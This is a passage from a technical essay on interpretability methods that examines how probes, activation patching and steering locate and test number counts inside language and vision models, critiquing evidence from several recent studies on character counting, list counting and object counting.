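| Five birds | (5, 5) |

The state always determines the number of cats, but no linear probe can recover it exactly. A probe with weights (1, 0) counts birds as cats. Weights of (1, −1) avoid this error but give −5 cats for the five dogs. If the three animals are equally common, and so are the counts from 1 to 9, the best linear probe for cats has an R² of 0.68.

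A single unit in the next layer could still recover the number exactly. With the weights (1, −1), it would compute 5 for the cats, −5 for the dogs and 0 for the birds, and ReLU would turn the −5 into 0. The next-layer argument for linear probes therefore doesn't work in reverse, because a unit in the next layer may be able to recover a number that a linear probe can't.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use the bound from Garg and colleagues to estimate how large this problem might be. With a million features, of which 100 are active at a time, nonlinear decoding needs about 920 values and linear decoding needs about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,000. Both estimates are rough because they set the unknown constants in the formulas to 1.

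A linear probe may fail on combinations of features that were missing from its training data. In the animal example, if the training passages mention only cats and dogs, the weights (1, 0) predict the number of cats perfectly, but they give an estimate of five cats for a passage about five birds. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested probes on new combinations in simulations with known features, where the task was to decide whether one feature's value was above 0.5. With up to 500 features, linear probes were right 83 percent of the time on these combinations. The researchers also tried a method that learns the features' directions and then looks for a few active features that would explain each state. It was right 92 percent of the time, and about 97 percent when they gave it the true directions.

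The evidence from real language models is much weaker. Using states from Gemma 2 2B on eight text-classification datasets, the same method averaged 95.8 percent and linear probes 95.6 percent. These datasets don't test new combinations of features or involve counting, so it is unclear how often superposition hides a number from a linear probe.

### Too few examples

A probe with too little training data can miss a number that the network stores in a perfectly linear way. Suppose that the number is an exact weighted sum of d values and that the hidden states vary equally in all directions. With n training examples, where n is less than d, the regression learns only the part of the weights that lies in the n directions covered by the examples. If it sets the rest to 0, its average R² on new examples is

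R² ≈ n / d

With 4,096 values and 1,000 examples, this is only 0.24. Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so a probe can often work with far fewer examples, as Venkatesh's did with 12.

Lack of data may partly explain why Yuchi and colleagues' Mistral-7B probe did so much worse on scientific papers, where it had about as many weights as training examples. A researcher can check for this by training the probe on increasing amounts of data. If the test score is still rising once all the data is in use, the low score is weak evidence that the network lacks the number.

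A probe's success also depends on the type of text it was trained on. In the follow-up study, probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary text, while probes trained on ordinary text worked on both.

### What a richer probe assumes

A sinusoidal probe can succeed where a linear regression fails because it builds in an assumption about how the network encodes the number. If that assumption is right, the probe can learn from very little data. In the follow-up study, the researchers trained a new version of the probe, in which each feature follows a single wave, on six days of the week and tested it on the seventh. They held out each day in turn, and the probe identified the missing day six times out of seven in each of the six models. With months, it was right 11 times out of 12.

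The only errors were on Monday and January, the first items in their lists. When the researchers reversed the lists, the errors moved to Sunday and December, so the probe must have caused them, not the models' representation of Monday. The researchers suspect that the probe's formula fails at zero.

The hypothesis can also be wrong for a particular model. The sinusoidal probe of Kadlčík and colleagues had low accuracy on OLMo 2 32B, whose number embeddings show little regular wave pattern. Yet the model got only 0.05 percent of additions and 0.37 percent of subtractions wrong. It could not do this without the values of the numbers, so a failed sinusoidal probe is no better evidence that a number is absent than a failed linear probe.

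Interventions can also test whether the model can use the assumed code. The probe had misread four numbers in the small Llama model, so Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of those numbers until the probe read them correctly. The model's error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6 to 13.0 percent. The experiment is small, but it suggests that the model can use the code.

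A general nonlinear probe doesn't assume a particular code, but it may compute the number instead of reading it from the network's state. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the probe might have read the two numbers in the question and added them. To test this, they trained nonlinear probes on layer 5 states to recover the digits of the two numbers. These were 88 to 100 percent accurate, but probes for the sum became accurate only in much later layers. If the probes could add, those for the sum should have been accurate at layer 5 too. This is reasonable evidence that probes of this size don't learn to add from 560 training examples, though a larger probe with more data might well do so.

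A researcher can also keep the probe linear and change what it predicts, fitting separate linear regressions for the number n, its logarithm, and the sine and cosine of 2πn/T for several periods T. For the numbers stored only by their last digit, the regressions for T = 10 would have an R² of 1, compared with 0.006 for the number itself. Trying many periods makes a lucky good score more likely, so the control should repeat the whole search on shuffled numbers.

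### When a failure is informative

A low probe score is evidence that the number is absent if the same procedure would have found the number had it been there. The researcher needs enough data that adding more no longer raises the probe's test score, and needs to have tried several formats for the number, including at least a line, a logarithm, separate categories and circles. The researcher also needs a positive control, in which the same procedure recovers a number that the hidden states are known to contain.

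The layer 5 experiment of Sun and colleagues comes close to this. Nonlinear probes recovered the digits of the two numbers but not their sum. Because the probes succeeded on the digits, we can rule out noisy states and problems with the data or training. Their failure on the sum is therefore fairly good evidence that the model had not yet put it into an easily readable form at this early layer.

To check the probes for the number of cats, a researcher could add passages that state the total as a numeral and see whether the probes recover it at the same position. That control may be too easy, since the network might represent a written numeral more strongly than a count. A more precise control is to add an artificial count to the saved hidden states, along a random direction or around a circle in a random plane, and weaken it until the probes no longer detect it. If the probes can detect an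 artificial count that accounts for 1 percent of the variation in the states but detect no real one, then any real count in those formats probably accounts for less than 1 percent. The network could still represent the count at another token position or in a format that nobody has tried.

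## Does the layer where a count is decodable show where it is computed?

The layer where a probe best decodes a count may not be the layer where the network computes it. A plateau like Garcia's is weak evidence of where that happens, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers added. A peak is not much better, because the score can fall while the count stays the same.

Suppose the count varies along one direction with a variance of 1, and other features add a variance of 0.16 along the same direction, which the probe can't subtract. R² is then 1/1.16, or about 0.86. If the next ten layers don't change the count but raise the interference to 0.66, R² falls to 0.60. R² then has a clear peak across layers, although the network didn't change the count at the peak or afterwards.

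### Copying a count and adding one up

Attention causes a further problem, because it moves information between positions. Suppose that a probe at the question mark after a passage about three cats fails until layer 12 and then succeeds. At least two very different networks would produce this curve:

- A copying network keeps a running count. By layer 2, its states at the three cats contain 1, 2 and 3. At layer 12, an attention head at the question mark attends to the last cat and copies the 3.
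- An adding network only marks each cat with a 1. At layer 12, a head at the question mark averages these marks over the whole passage, and for passages of equal length a linear probe can convert the average to 3.

The copying network computes the count in its first two layers, and layer 12 only moves it. In the adding network, no single state contains the count before layer 12. The states at the three cats together determine it, but a probe that reads one position at a time can't decode it.

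Real models may both keep running counts and combine information when they answer. In the models that Shan and colleagues studied, running counts form at the city records in shallow layers. Certain attention heads at the answer position then attend to many records at once and combine what they contain.

### A network that counts squares and rectangles

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares probing and patching at every layer of ViT-B/32, a vision transformer that divides an image into square patches and processes each patch as a token. The model has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, and each hidden state has 768 values. An extra token, CLS, collects information about the whole image, and the classifier takes only its final state as input.

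Huang and Chang fine-tuned the network to count from 1 to 10 black objects, either squares that filled one patch or rectangles that filled three. The dataset had 1,000 images, 100 for each count, with 750 used for training and 250 for testing. By the end of training, the network made no mistakes on either set. Huang and Chang then took the CLS token, one random object token and one random background token from each image, and trained a linear classifier on each kind of token to predict the number of objects.

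For the patching experiments, they used pairs of images. The basic pair consisted of an image with a square A and a rectangle B, and the same image without B. They copied states from one run into the other, one layer at a time, and measured the difference between the output scores for "2" and "1". The results were:

| Copied state | From | Into | Prediction | Layers with this effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
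| Object B | Two objects | One object | 1 → 2 | Early |
| Empty patches where B would be | One object | Two objects | 2 → 1 | Early |
| Object A | Two objects | One object | 1 → 2 | Middle |
| Object A | One object | Two objects | 2 → 1 | Middle |
| CLS | Two objects | One object | 1 → 2 | Last |
| CLS | One object | Two objects | 2 → 1 | Last |

In the experiments with object A, both images contain A in the same place, so copying its state doesn't add or remove an object. The prediction still changed, so by the middle layers A's state must contain something about the rest of the image.

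The probes had low accuracy on all three kinds of token in the early layers. In the middle layers, their accuracy on the CLS token rose above 90 percent, although copying this token did not yet change the prediction. Copying the object tokens could change the prediction in these layers, but the count was only weakly decodable from them. Accuracy on the object tokens passed 90 percent only in the last layers, where copying them had no effect. A researcher who relied on the probes would have misidentified the layers where the CLS and object tokens affect the prediction.

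### Why a readable token can have no effect

Part of this result follows from the network's architecture. The classifier takes only the CLS token as input, so patching an object token after the last attention step can't change the prediction, whatever the token contains.

The wiring doesn't explain the whole result. In an example with four objects, patching had no effect at layer 9, even though at least two attention steps remained. Huang and Chang suggest that attention no longer carries the count from the object tokens to the CLS token at this depth. Or so many tokens may contain the same count by then that replacing one has little effect. With the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, ViT-B/32 has 49 patches. If the CLS token averaged the count over all of them, replacing one would move the average by only about 2 percent of the difference between the original and replacement counts.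 Replacing all 49 patch tokens at once, but not the CLS token, would distinguish the two explanations.

The lack of effect from the CLS token in the middle layers is also ambiguous. Suppose the network has written 40 percent of its evidence about the count into this token by layer 6 and writes the other 60 percent later. The score for "2" ends up 10 points above the score for "1" in a two-object image, and 10 points below it in a one-object image. If we copy the CLS token at layer 6 from the two-object run into the one-object run, the final difference is 4 − 6 = −2. The prediction is still 1, even though the copied state moved the difference by 8 points, from −10 to −2. The size of the change in the scores is therefore a better measure than whether the prediction flips.

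The count may also have been more decodable from the middle-layer object tokens than the probe's test accuracy suggests. The probe had only 750 training images for the 768 values in each state, so more data might have raised its accuracy. The CLS probe succeeded with the same number of images, but its task was easier because object tokens also differ in shape and location. However, the object probes passed 90 percent in the last layers despite those differences, so the count was probably harder to read in the middle layers, even if the exact accuracy there is uncertain. The images are synthetic, so repeating the test with 10,000 of them would be easy.

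Further patching experiments suggest why the count was hard to read. Huang and Chang took an image with a rectangle and three squares and copied the rectangle's state into an image with only the rectangle. At layers 6 to 8, this raised the prediction from 1 to 2, rather than to 4, the count in the first image. Copying the state of one square as well raised it to 3 at layers 6 and 7. Copying the states of the rectangle and any two squares never raised it to 4. Each object token seems to contain only part of the evidence for the total, so a probe that predicts the total from one token would do poorly. Huang and Chang report the same general pattern across 20 pairs of images, all with a single trained network. They call their account of how the count moves preliminary.

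### How a language model counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Anthropic's October 2025 study of line breaking, goes much further in tracing a count from the components that write it to those that read it. The researchers inserted line breaks into ordinary prose so that no line exceeded a fixed width between 15 and 150 characters. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which learns the width from the earlier lines and predicts most of the later breaks correctly.

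Predicting a line break requires several numbers that the text never states. In one prompt, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the current line has reached 42. The next word would be "aluminum", which takes ten characters including its space and full stop. Only eight remain, so the model predicts a line break.

A linear regression on the states after layer 1, the second layer, predicts the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985. However, the average states for the counts 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six directions contain 95 percent of its variation. The researchers give two reasons for the curve: a straight line would need some very large values to leave enough space between 150 points, and a curve allows attention to compare the count with the line width.

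To see why, let i be the number of characters so far and k the line width. An attention score is a product of values from two positions, here the current token and the last line break. If each position stored its number along a line, the score would be proportional to i·k, which simply increases with both. If each stored its number as an angle on a circle, with θ degrees for each character, the score could be

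cos(θ(i + ε − k))

The head attends most to the line break when i + ε = k, which is when ε characters remain. The researchers found heads that work in roughly this way and call them boundary heads. One such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the summed outputs of several heads with different values of ε distinguish them.

In its late layers, the model represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular sets of directions. A plane can therefore separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, using this plane to predict line breaks gave an AUROC of 0.91.

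### No single head contains the count

The line-breaking study also traced how the model produces the character count. For the first few tokens of a line, each important head in the first layer attends only to the last line break. It then spreads its attention over recent tokens, so the share of attention on the line break indicates roughly how many tokens have passed. The head converts this token count to characters at about four per token and adjusts the result if the tokens are longer or shorter than average.

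One head makes this switch after about four tokens, so its output carries little information about positions late in a line. Other heads switch later. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, and only the sum of the outputs forms the curve. The combined output of five heads in the first layer predicts the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. According to *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, attention affects the count about four times as much as the MLPs do.

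The early probe scores therefore occur near where the model computes the count, but they don't identify what computes it; the evidence for that comes from the outputs and attention of individual heads. The researchers also tested their account by inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt. These characters mark positions in lists of code changes. Heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attended to "@@", and the prediction of a line break became much weaker. Most of the other 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

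The researchers first used only probes and patching, which "turned out poorly". They hadn't separated the line width from the character count and didn't expect the model to represent the width only at line breaks. A layer-by-layer curve for the wrong quantity or position would not have revealed either mistake. They found the right quantities with a method that breaks hidden states into many features without requiring anyone to specify in advance what to look for.

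### The same count in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), Sinii and Balagansky looked for the character count in seven open models. They wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and fitted a linear probe at every layer. The best layers were:

| Model | Best layer | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 3 | 0.744 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 |
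| Pythia-410M | 6 | 0.724 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.491 |

None of these peaks is in the first two layers, where a probe on Claude 3.5 Haiku already reaches an R² of 0.985. R² is also lower for the open models. If the counts are spread evenly up to 150, their standard deviation is about 43 characters, so an R² of 0.791 corresponds to a typical error of about 20 characters. The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku used a mixture of line widths, which makes the R² values hard to compare directly.

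The probes' scores also don't reliably indicate how well the models break lines. The two Pythia models have nearly the same R², but the smaller one predicts 36 percent of line breaks correctly and the larger one 64 percent. The Gemma 3 models predict between 64 and 75 percent correctly, even though the probe for the 4-billion-parameter version explains less than half of the variance. This model may represent the count in a way that a linear regression fits poorly, in which case layer 18 is where the representation is closest to a straight line. Sinii and Balagansky describe the probe results as correlational rather than causal.

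In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used both probes and interventions on Llama 3.1 8B. Their probes also scored highest at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86 on counts from 20 to 150. When they removed the three main directions of the count at this layer, the model's line breaks became much less accurate, while removing three random directions had little or no effect. The model therefore seems to use something in these directions at layer 5.

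But most of what limits the model's accuracy may not be at the layer where the count is easiest to decode. The original model's line breaks were off by 13.5 characters on average. Todd and colleagues fine-tuned it to arrange the counts at layer 5 along an ideal helix, without training it on the line breaks, and the error fell to 7.3. When they copied just the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Copying states from later layers recovered much more of the improvement. The training had changed something outside the three directions in which they measured the count, even though those directions were at the layer with the best probe score.

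### Running counts that move to another list

Another way to find a count is to move a hidden state into a new prompt and see what count the model gives. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2026) built a tool called CountScope to do this in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They wrote a short prompt with a placeholder item and a question about how many items there are, then replaced the placeholder's hidden states with those of an item from another list. If the model answers "4" when given the states of the fourth apple in a list, those states contain a 4 in a form the model can use. CountScope has no weights to train, so it can't learn the count from labelled examples.

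In Qwen2.5, with the question before the list, this worked well for lists of identical items. The model gave the right position with a probability of at least 0.94 for the first seven items and 0.84 for the eighth and ninth. In lists of different fruits, the probability fell to 0.57 for the fifth item and 0.12 for the ninth.

The count was still available in these mixed lists, but at the commas. The third comma gave the answer 4, the number of the next item, and the eighth gave 9 with a probability of 0.90. A study that examined only the fruits would have placed the count in the wrong position or concluded that the model hardly represents it.

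The commas also affect the answer. When Hasani and colleagues copied the first comma's states into all the other commas, the probability of the correct total fell by 0.97 or more for lists of six or more items. However, Qwen2.5 doesn't always need commas. On lists of identical items that came before the question, it was right 92 percent of the time with ordinary commas, 8 percent with some commas replaced by random separators, and 97 percent with no separators. It therefore seems to use commas as a shortcut when they are present and to count some other way when they aren't. Llama 3's accuracy, by contrast, fell from 94 to 19 percent without separators.

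Hasani and colleagues also tested whether a running count continues in a new list. They copied the last k items of one list over the first k items of another. If the first list has five apples, the second has four and k is 2, a continued count should end at 5 + 4 − 2 = 7. Their score averages the rise in the predicted answer's probability and the fall in the original answer's. With two items copied and the question placed first, Qwen2.5 scored 0.90 out of a possible 1.

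Low values of this score can be misleading. With one copied item, the score was 0.23, but the probability of the predicted answer was 0. The whole score came from the original answer becoming less likely, which would happen if the copied item only disrupted the model's computation.

The results also depend on whether the question comes before or after the list. When it came after, as in the cat prompts, the score with two copied items was only 0.16, although Qwen2.5 counted identical items equally well in both arrangements. The evidence for a running count that moves between lists therefore applies mainly to prompts in which the model reads the question before the list. When the question comes last, the model may do more of the counting at the question, so it may compute the same count in different places for different prompts.

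The researchers then looked for the layer at which an item's running count becomes available. They copied the item's states only up to a chosen layer and let the model compute the later layers in the new prompt. After the chosen layer, no more information from the original list could reach the item, so a correct answer means the count was already in the copied states. The counts from 1 to 9 became readable between layers 5 and 16 of 28, with small counts first. This is better evidence than a linear probe's score at the same layers, because the model itself had to use the copied states to answer.

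Models that count objects in images also move the count between positions. *Counting Circuits* (2026) patched 100 pairs of dot images and found that the image tokens have much less effect on the answer from layer 15 onward, while the effect of the last prompt token increases and peaks at layer 23. *Getting to the Point* (2026) found a similar transition in several models, but its depth varied with the model and how it was trained to count.

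### How to locate a count

To locate the number of cats in a network, we can start with two baselines at the position we are probing. The first is the embeddings, which show what a probe can read before any layer has acted. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* reports an R² of almost exactly 0 for a count in the embeddings, so its later scores can't come from the current symbol alone. The second is an untrained copy of the network. With random weights, attention usually spreads almost equally over the passage, so even the first layer can write something close to the average embedding into the last position. A probe may find the count there, as it would in the adding network.

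We then train probes for every layer at several kinds of position: the cats, the punctuation after them, the end of the passage, the question and the answer. The layer where the score first rises above both baselines is more useful than the layer where it peaks. If the count is readable at the last cat from layer 2 but at the question mark only from layer 12, attention may have copied it to the question mark. This comparison requires passages in which the running count and the position vary independently.

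Next, we patch the same layers and positions, using pairs of passages that differ in their number of cats. We should record how far the output scores move, and patch groups of positions as well as single ones, in case several contain the same count. If the probe and patching results disagree, as they did in the vision transformer, we can't tell from the probe score alone where the count is computed.

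To find out what writes the count, we can divide the probe's estimate among the components of the network. Since the hidden state h is the running sum of the embedding e, the attention heads' outputs a_i and the MLPs' outputs m_i, the estimate, apart from its constant, is

w·h = w·e + Σ w·a_i + Σ w·m_i

If one head's term rises with the number of cats and the others hardly change, that head supplies most of what the probe reads. We then repeat the procedure at the positions that head attends to. To find out which later heads use the count, we can block them one at a time from attending to the position and check whether the answer changes. Removing components has the same limits as removing directions, since another route may carry the same count.

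Suppose that two researchers still disagree about the probe that first succeeds at the question mark in layer 12. One thinks that the layer adds up the cats, and the other thinks that it copies a finished count. There is also a third possibility. When Hasani and colleagues replaced the last item of a list with one that had a lower running count, the answer often fell by only one, as if the model had taken the highest count left in the list. For a passage with three cats, interventions just before layer 12 would give different answers in the three cases:

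| Intervention | Copies the last count | Takes the highest count | Adds up the cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the last cat's state with the last one from a five-cat passage | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Replace the last cat's state with the one from a one-cat passage | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Replace the state of a dog before the last cat with the first cat's state | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The copied states should come from the same token positions as the ones they replace. If the answers match one column, the dispute over layer 12 is largely settled. If they fall in between, the network may combine several methods or divide the computation among many components, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does in its first two layers. No single layer would then compute the count, but we could still measure how much each component contributes to it.

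## If the probe is right and the model is wrong, does the model have the count?

Four preprints from 2026 claim that language models often have a correct count that they fail to state. Each compares probes with the models' own answers, and the probes are usually much more accurate. If the claim is right, the models' errors come more from expressing counts than from counting.

Suppose that a passage mentions five cats, a probe estimates 5 from the model's hidden state, and the model answers "7". There are at least three possible explanations:

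- Finished count: the network has worked out the 5, and a later step keeps it out of the answer.
- Partial evidence: the hidden state contains information from which one could work out the 5, and the probe, which was fitted to correct counts, supplies the last step.
- Covariate: the probe reads something that goes with the count, such as the length of the passage.

### Count directions and digit rows

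Garcia gives the most detailed argument for a finished count. At each layer of Qwen3-8B, Garcia compared the ridge probe's weights with the output head's rows for the numbers 1 to 20. The average absolute cosine was 0.016, compared with 0.013 for random directions, where 1 means the same direction or its opposite and 0 means a right angle. Garcia concludes that the model has the count but stores it in a direction that the output head doesn't read.

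But the output head's scores depend on the direction along which the network writes the count, which can differ greatly from a probe's weights. If one more cat adds the vector v to the final hidden state, the score for the digit k changes by

r_k·v

where r_k is the row for k. Garcia also tried two methods that should come closer to v. One takes the difference between average states, and the other, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the main direction in which the states vary. In the last five layers, these directions had cosines of 0.038 and 0.040 with the number rows. Garcia describes them as near random, but they are about three times the random value and more than two standard deviations above it.

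Even a small cosine may be enough for counting. When Garcia fine-tuned the digit rows on counting prompts, the model's accuracy rose from 24.5 to 51.5 percent, although the rows' cosine with the probe's weights rose only from 0.007 to 0.028. Garcia treats anything up to 0.032 as nearly perpendicular. The original output head also recovers some of the count. When Garcia applied it to the state at the last position after layer 26, it ranked the correct number first among the numbers for 41.6 percent of prompts. Always choosing the same number would be right 17 percent of the time, because the six possible counts were equally common.

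Cosines with individual rows can also miss the relevant direction. The digit rows are similar to each other, with an average cosine of 0.735, and whatever they share raises the scores of all nine digits together. The choice between 4 and 5 depends on the difference between their rows. In Garcia's results on a related task, naming the largest number in a passage, the probe's direction had an average cosine of 0.019 with the digit rows, which is no better than chance. But its cosine with the axis along which the rows are ordered was 0.088, far above chance.

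### What retraining nine rows can show

Garcia then retrained only the 36,864 weights in the rows for the digits 1 to 9. When the answer had to be one of these digits, accuracy rose from 13.7 to 60.7 percent. Garcia takes this as evidence that the misaligned rows had kept the count out of the answer.

However, retraining the rows amounts to training a multiclass linear probe on the final hidden state and installing it in the model. The result shows that a new linear map can often recover the count from that state. It doesn't show that the model had already computed the count, because training on several hundred correct answers could also have produced rows that compute it from partial evidence. The new rows were also right for 92 percent of passages with one cat but only 31 percent of those with seven, although the ridge probe was almost always right for both.

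In free generation, where the model can write any token, the retrained version scored 0 percent because it wrote no digits. In a test that allowed eight tokens, the original model wrote a digit in 99.7 percent of cases and was right 25.5 percent of the time, while the retrained model never wrote a digit. The new rows can distinguish between digits, but they seem to have made every digit less likely than other tokens.

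How often the original model fails also depends on how it is tested. Its accuracy in free generation was 0.1, 7.2, 25.5 and 38.8 percent in four tests that differed in prompt format and the number of tokens allowed. On more natural sentences in a chat format, it was 88.7 percent. In one set of 600 artificial prompts, the most likely next token was always something like a space, a line break or a punctuation mark, never a digit. Comparing the model's scores for the digits at that position may therefore test it too early, before it has given a count. The failure is still real, because the model was usually wrong on the artificial prompts even when it went on to write a digit.

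Garcia got much better results with a larger change, training small additions to the attention weights in every layer (7.67 million parameters in all). Accuracy in free generation rose to 83.1 percent. Garcia interprets this as better routing of a count that already existed, but the training may have improved the counting too. At the last layer, a probe's R² rose from 0.974 to 0.998, which cut the unexplained variance from 2.6 to 0.2 percent. In a comparison of placements, additions to the MLPs brought accuracy to 96 percent and additions to attention to only 63.5 percent, although this was a single training run.

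### A signal that rises with the count

Garcia's R² of 0.977 at layer 0 is weak evidence of a finished count, because averaging the hidden states over the cats can do part of the counting. R² is also very high from layer 2 onward at the last prompt position, where this problem doesn't arise, but even there the probe may be reading something less than a finished count.

Suppose that an attention head at the last position attends only to the cats and to the first token of the prompt, and that each cat gets a tenth as much attention as the first token. With n cats, their share of the head's attention is

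n / (n + 10)

As n goes from 1 to 9, this share rises from 0.09 to 0.47, and a linear probe can estimate n from it with an R² of about 0.98. Several such heads with different weights would make the estimate more accurate. These heads only have to recognize cats, which a network could plausibly do in its first few layers.

A network with such a signal still has to choose among nine digits. If ĉ is its estimate of the count, it could give each digit k the score

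s_k = kĉ − k²/2

which is highest for the digit closest to ĉ. For ĉ = 3, the scores of the digits 1 to 5 are 2.5, 4, 4.5, 4 and 2.5. When researchers round a probe's estimate to the nearest integer, they carry out this step for the model. We could reasonably call the signal a count before this step, but then more than its expression is missing.

Garcia's classifier results hint that the network may do some of this step in later layers. Linear classifiers chose the right digit 47.8 percent of the time from the layer 2 states and 100 percent of the time from the final states. A rounded regression at layer 2 was right 96 percent of the time, so the early state seems to contain a graded signal that the network hasn't yet sorted into separate numbers. This comparison is only suggestive, because a linear classifier could in principle use the scores s_k, and the tests may have used different prompts.

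The probes can't produce every answer, though. On math word problems with single-digit answers, Garcia's probes had an R² of at most 0.016, so their success with cats must depend on something specific about these hidden states.

Another of Garcia's experiments tests the idea that the digit rows are the obstacle. The prompts mentioned two kinds of animal and asked which appeared more often, so the answer was an animal rather than a digit. A probe could read the number of one animal with an R² of 0.9998, but the model was right 51.4 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. Garcia argues that the same bottleneck affects both tasks, but misaligned digit rows can't explain a failure to name an animal. A simpler explanation is that the later layers don't use the number the probe reads, at least with this kind of prompt. The test set had only 136 prompts, so it would be useful to repeat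 the experiment with more.

### Lists that models count wrongly

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (September 2026) compares probe predictions with model answers list by list. The researchers gave seven open models 520 lists of 3 to 15 common words and asked how many items each list contained. The models were right on 30 to 89 percent of the lists, and linear probes on the last layer were right on 92 to 98 percent.

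Probes with such high accuracy will often be right when a model is wrong, even if the two have nothing to do with each other. If the errors are independent, the share of lists on which this happens should be

probe accuracy × (1 − model accuracy)

For four of the models, the shares were:

| Model | Model accuracy | Probe accuracy | Expected share | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 30.2% | 96.2% | 67.1% | 66.5% |
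| Gemma 2 27B | 39.2% | 91.9% | 55.9% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70.4% | 92.3% | 27.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88.7% | 95.8% | 10.8% | 9.8% |

The researchers acknowledge that these totals are not evidence of a hidden count. They rely instead on the probes' accuracy on the lists that the models counted wrongly, which is 85 to 96 percent, far above the control with shuffled labels. But this accuracy adds no information about how the probe and the model are related, because it is the share of lists on which the probe was right and the model was wrong, divided by the model's error rate. For Qwen2.5 32B, 25.2 percent divided by 29.6 percent is 85 percent.

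If the probe's errors are nearly independent of the model's, the information the probe reads has little to do with whether the model answers correctly. If the model took its answer from that information, and its mistakes came from errors in it, the probe should fail on the same lists. The result fits equally well with a model that finishes counting but doesn't use the count in its answer, or with a probe that reads a covariate that was never part of the counting.

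The obvious covariate is token position. In the paper's examples of common-word lists, each word is one token, so a list of 11 words takes 11 tokens. The rest of the prompt doesn't change, so the number of items can be worked out from the position where the answer starts. Shuffling the labels can't reveal this problem.

The researchers have the lists needed to test whether the probe reads the count or the token position. In their example, eleven rare words take 31 tokens and eleven random strings of letters and digits take 49. At that rate, three random strings take about 13 tokens, as many as 13 common words. A probe trained on common words would estimate 3 for these strings if it reads the count and about 13 if it reads the position. The researchers announce a test of this kind, in which they would apply a probe for Qwen2.5 32B to other types of list, but they report no result.

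### The digit that goes wrong

The probe for Qwen also reads a different position from the one where many errors occur. On lists of 11 common words, Qwen2.5 32B was right 5 percent of the time and tended to answer "12". The model writes these numbers one digit per token, and both answers start with "1", so the mistake happens at the second digit, one position after the probed state. When the researchers supplied the leading "1" for a list of 11, the model gave "2" a probability of 0.885 as the second digit and "1" a probability of 0.111.

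The researchers followed this second digit through the network by applying the model's own output head to the states at intermediate layers, a method called the logit lens. In a sample of wrongly counted lists of 11, 13 and 15 items, the two smaller Qwen models and Gemma 2 27B favoured the correct digit at intermediate layers and the wrong one only near the end. This is better evidence of a finished count than the probes' accuracy, because the output head was not trained on these lists and is applied at the position where the mistake occurs. But the method still only reads the state, and the output head may not decode intermediate states correctly.

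Interventions on the late layers give less clear evidence of a finished count. In Qwen2.5 32B, the researchers multiplied the output of one late MLP by −0.5, which should restore a correct count if that MLP was overwriting it. They chose the layer using half of the failures and tested on the other half, where the change corrected 20 percent of the wrong answers to odd-length lists. The rate was 25 percent for Qwen2.5 14B and 5.5 percent for Gemma. In a wider test on Qwen, the change corrected 84 answers and made 182 correct answers wrong. The MLP clearly affects the answer, but it also helps produce correct answers for other lists.

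The researchers also tried replacing the value that the probe reads with the target count, and reported no effect. If the target was the true length, we learn little from this, because the probe already read that length correctly for most of the wrong answers, and in those cases the edit would leave the state almost unchanged. A more informative test would be to write a 7 into the state for an 11-item list and check whether the answer falls.

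When Qwen2.5 32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B had to list the items before giving the number, their accuracy rose to between 97 and 100 percent. The models can evidently count these lists in several written steps, but this doesn't show whether they had finished the count before writing anything.

### Steering towards the right answer

*The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, from July 2026, makes a similar claim about four models that accept images, two from the InternVL2 series and two from Qwen3-VL. The researchers made 4,680 pictures of one to nine coloured shapes and trained probes on the hidden state at the last text token. Multiclass linear, circular and nonlinear probes generally had F1 scores above 80 percent. For each number, F1 combines how often the probe is right when it answers with that number and how many of the pictures with that number it identifies. Linear regression did much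 worse, especially in the later layers. The models' own accuracy ranged from 24 to 92 percent.

Every drawn picture uses shapes of a fixed size on a white background, so the probes might be reading the coloured area rather than the count, as in the dot pictures discussed earlier. The researchers also probed photographs, where the sizes vary but the setting can be a clue to the number. Drawn pictures with a constant total coloured area would be a better check.

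The paper's main causal evidence is a steering experiment on InternVL2-1B, the smallest of the four models. Let w_y be the multiclass probe's weights for the true count y, and w_ŷ its weights for the model's original answer ŷ. The researchers added a multiple of

(w_y − w_ŷ) / ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖

to the hidden state. If a picture has five objects and the model answered "7", this moves the state towards the probe's category for 5 and away from its category for 7. In one of the four picture sets, accuracy rose from about 27 to 46 percent, while steering in random directions didn't help.

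The formula includes the true answer, so the researchers supplied the correct count when they steered the model. Even if the model had no information about the count, steering it towards 5 whenever 5 is correct could raise its accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that the probe's directions can control the output, not that the model used or even had a stored count. A test could choose the target at random. If the model moves to 3 as readily as to 5 on a picture of five objects, the gain in the original experiment came from the researchers' choice of target. Another test could take the target from the probe's estimate, so that the count at least comes from the hidden state.

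The edits may also have been very large. Each one adds a vector whose length is α/√d times that of the hidden state, where d is the number of values in the state, and the researchers tried α from 5 to 65. When d is 900, α = 30 adds a vector as long as the state itself. We may learn little from an edit that large about how the model normally produces an answer.

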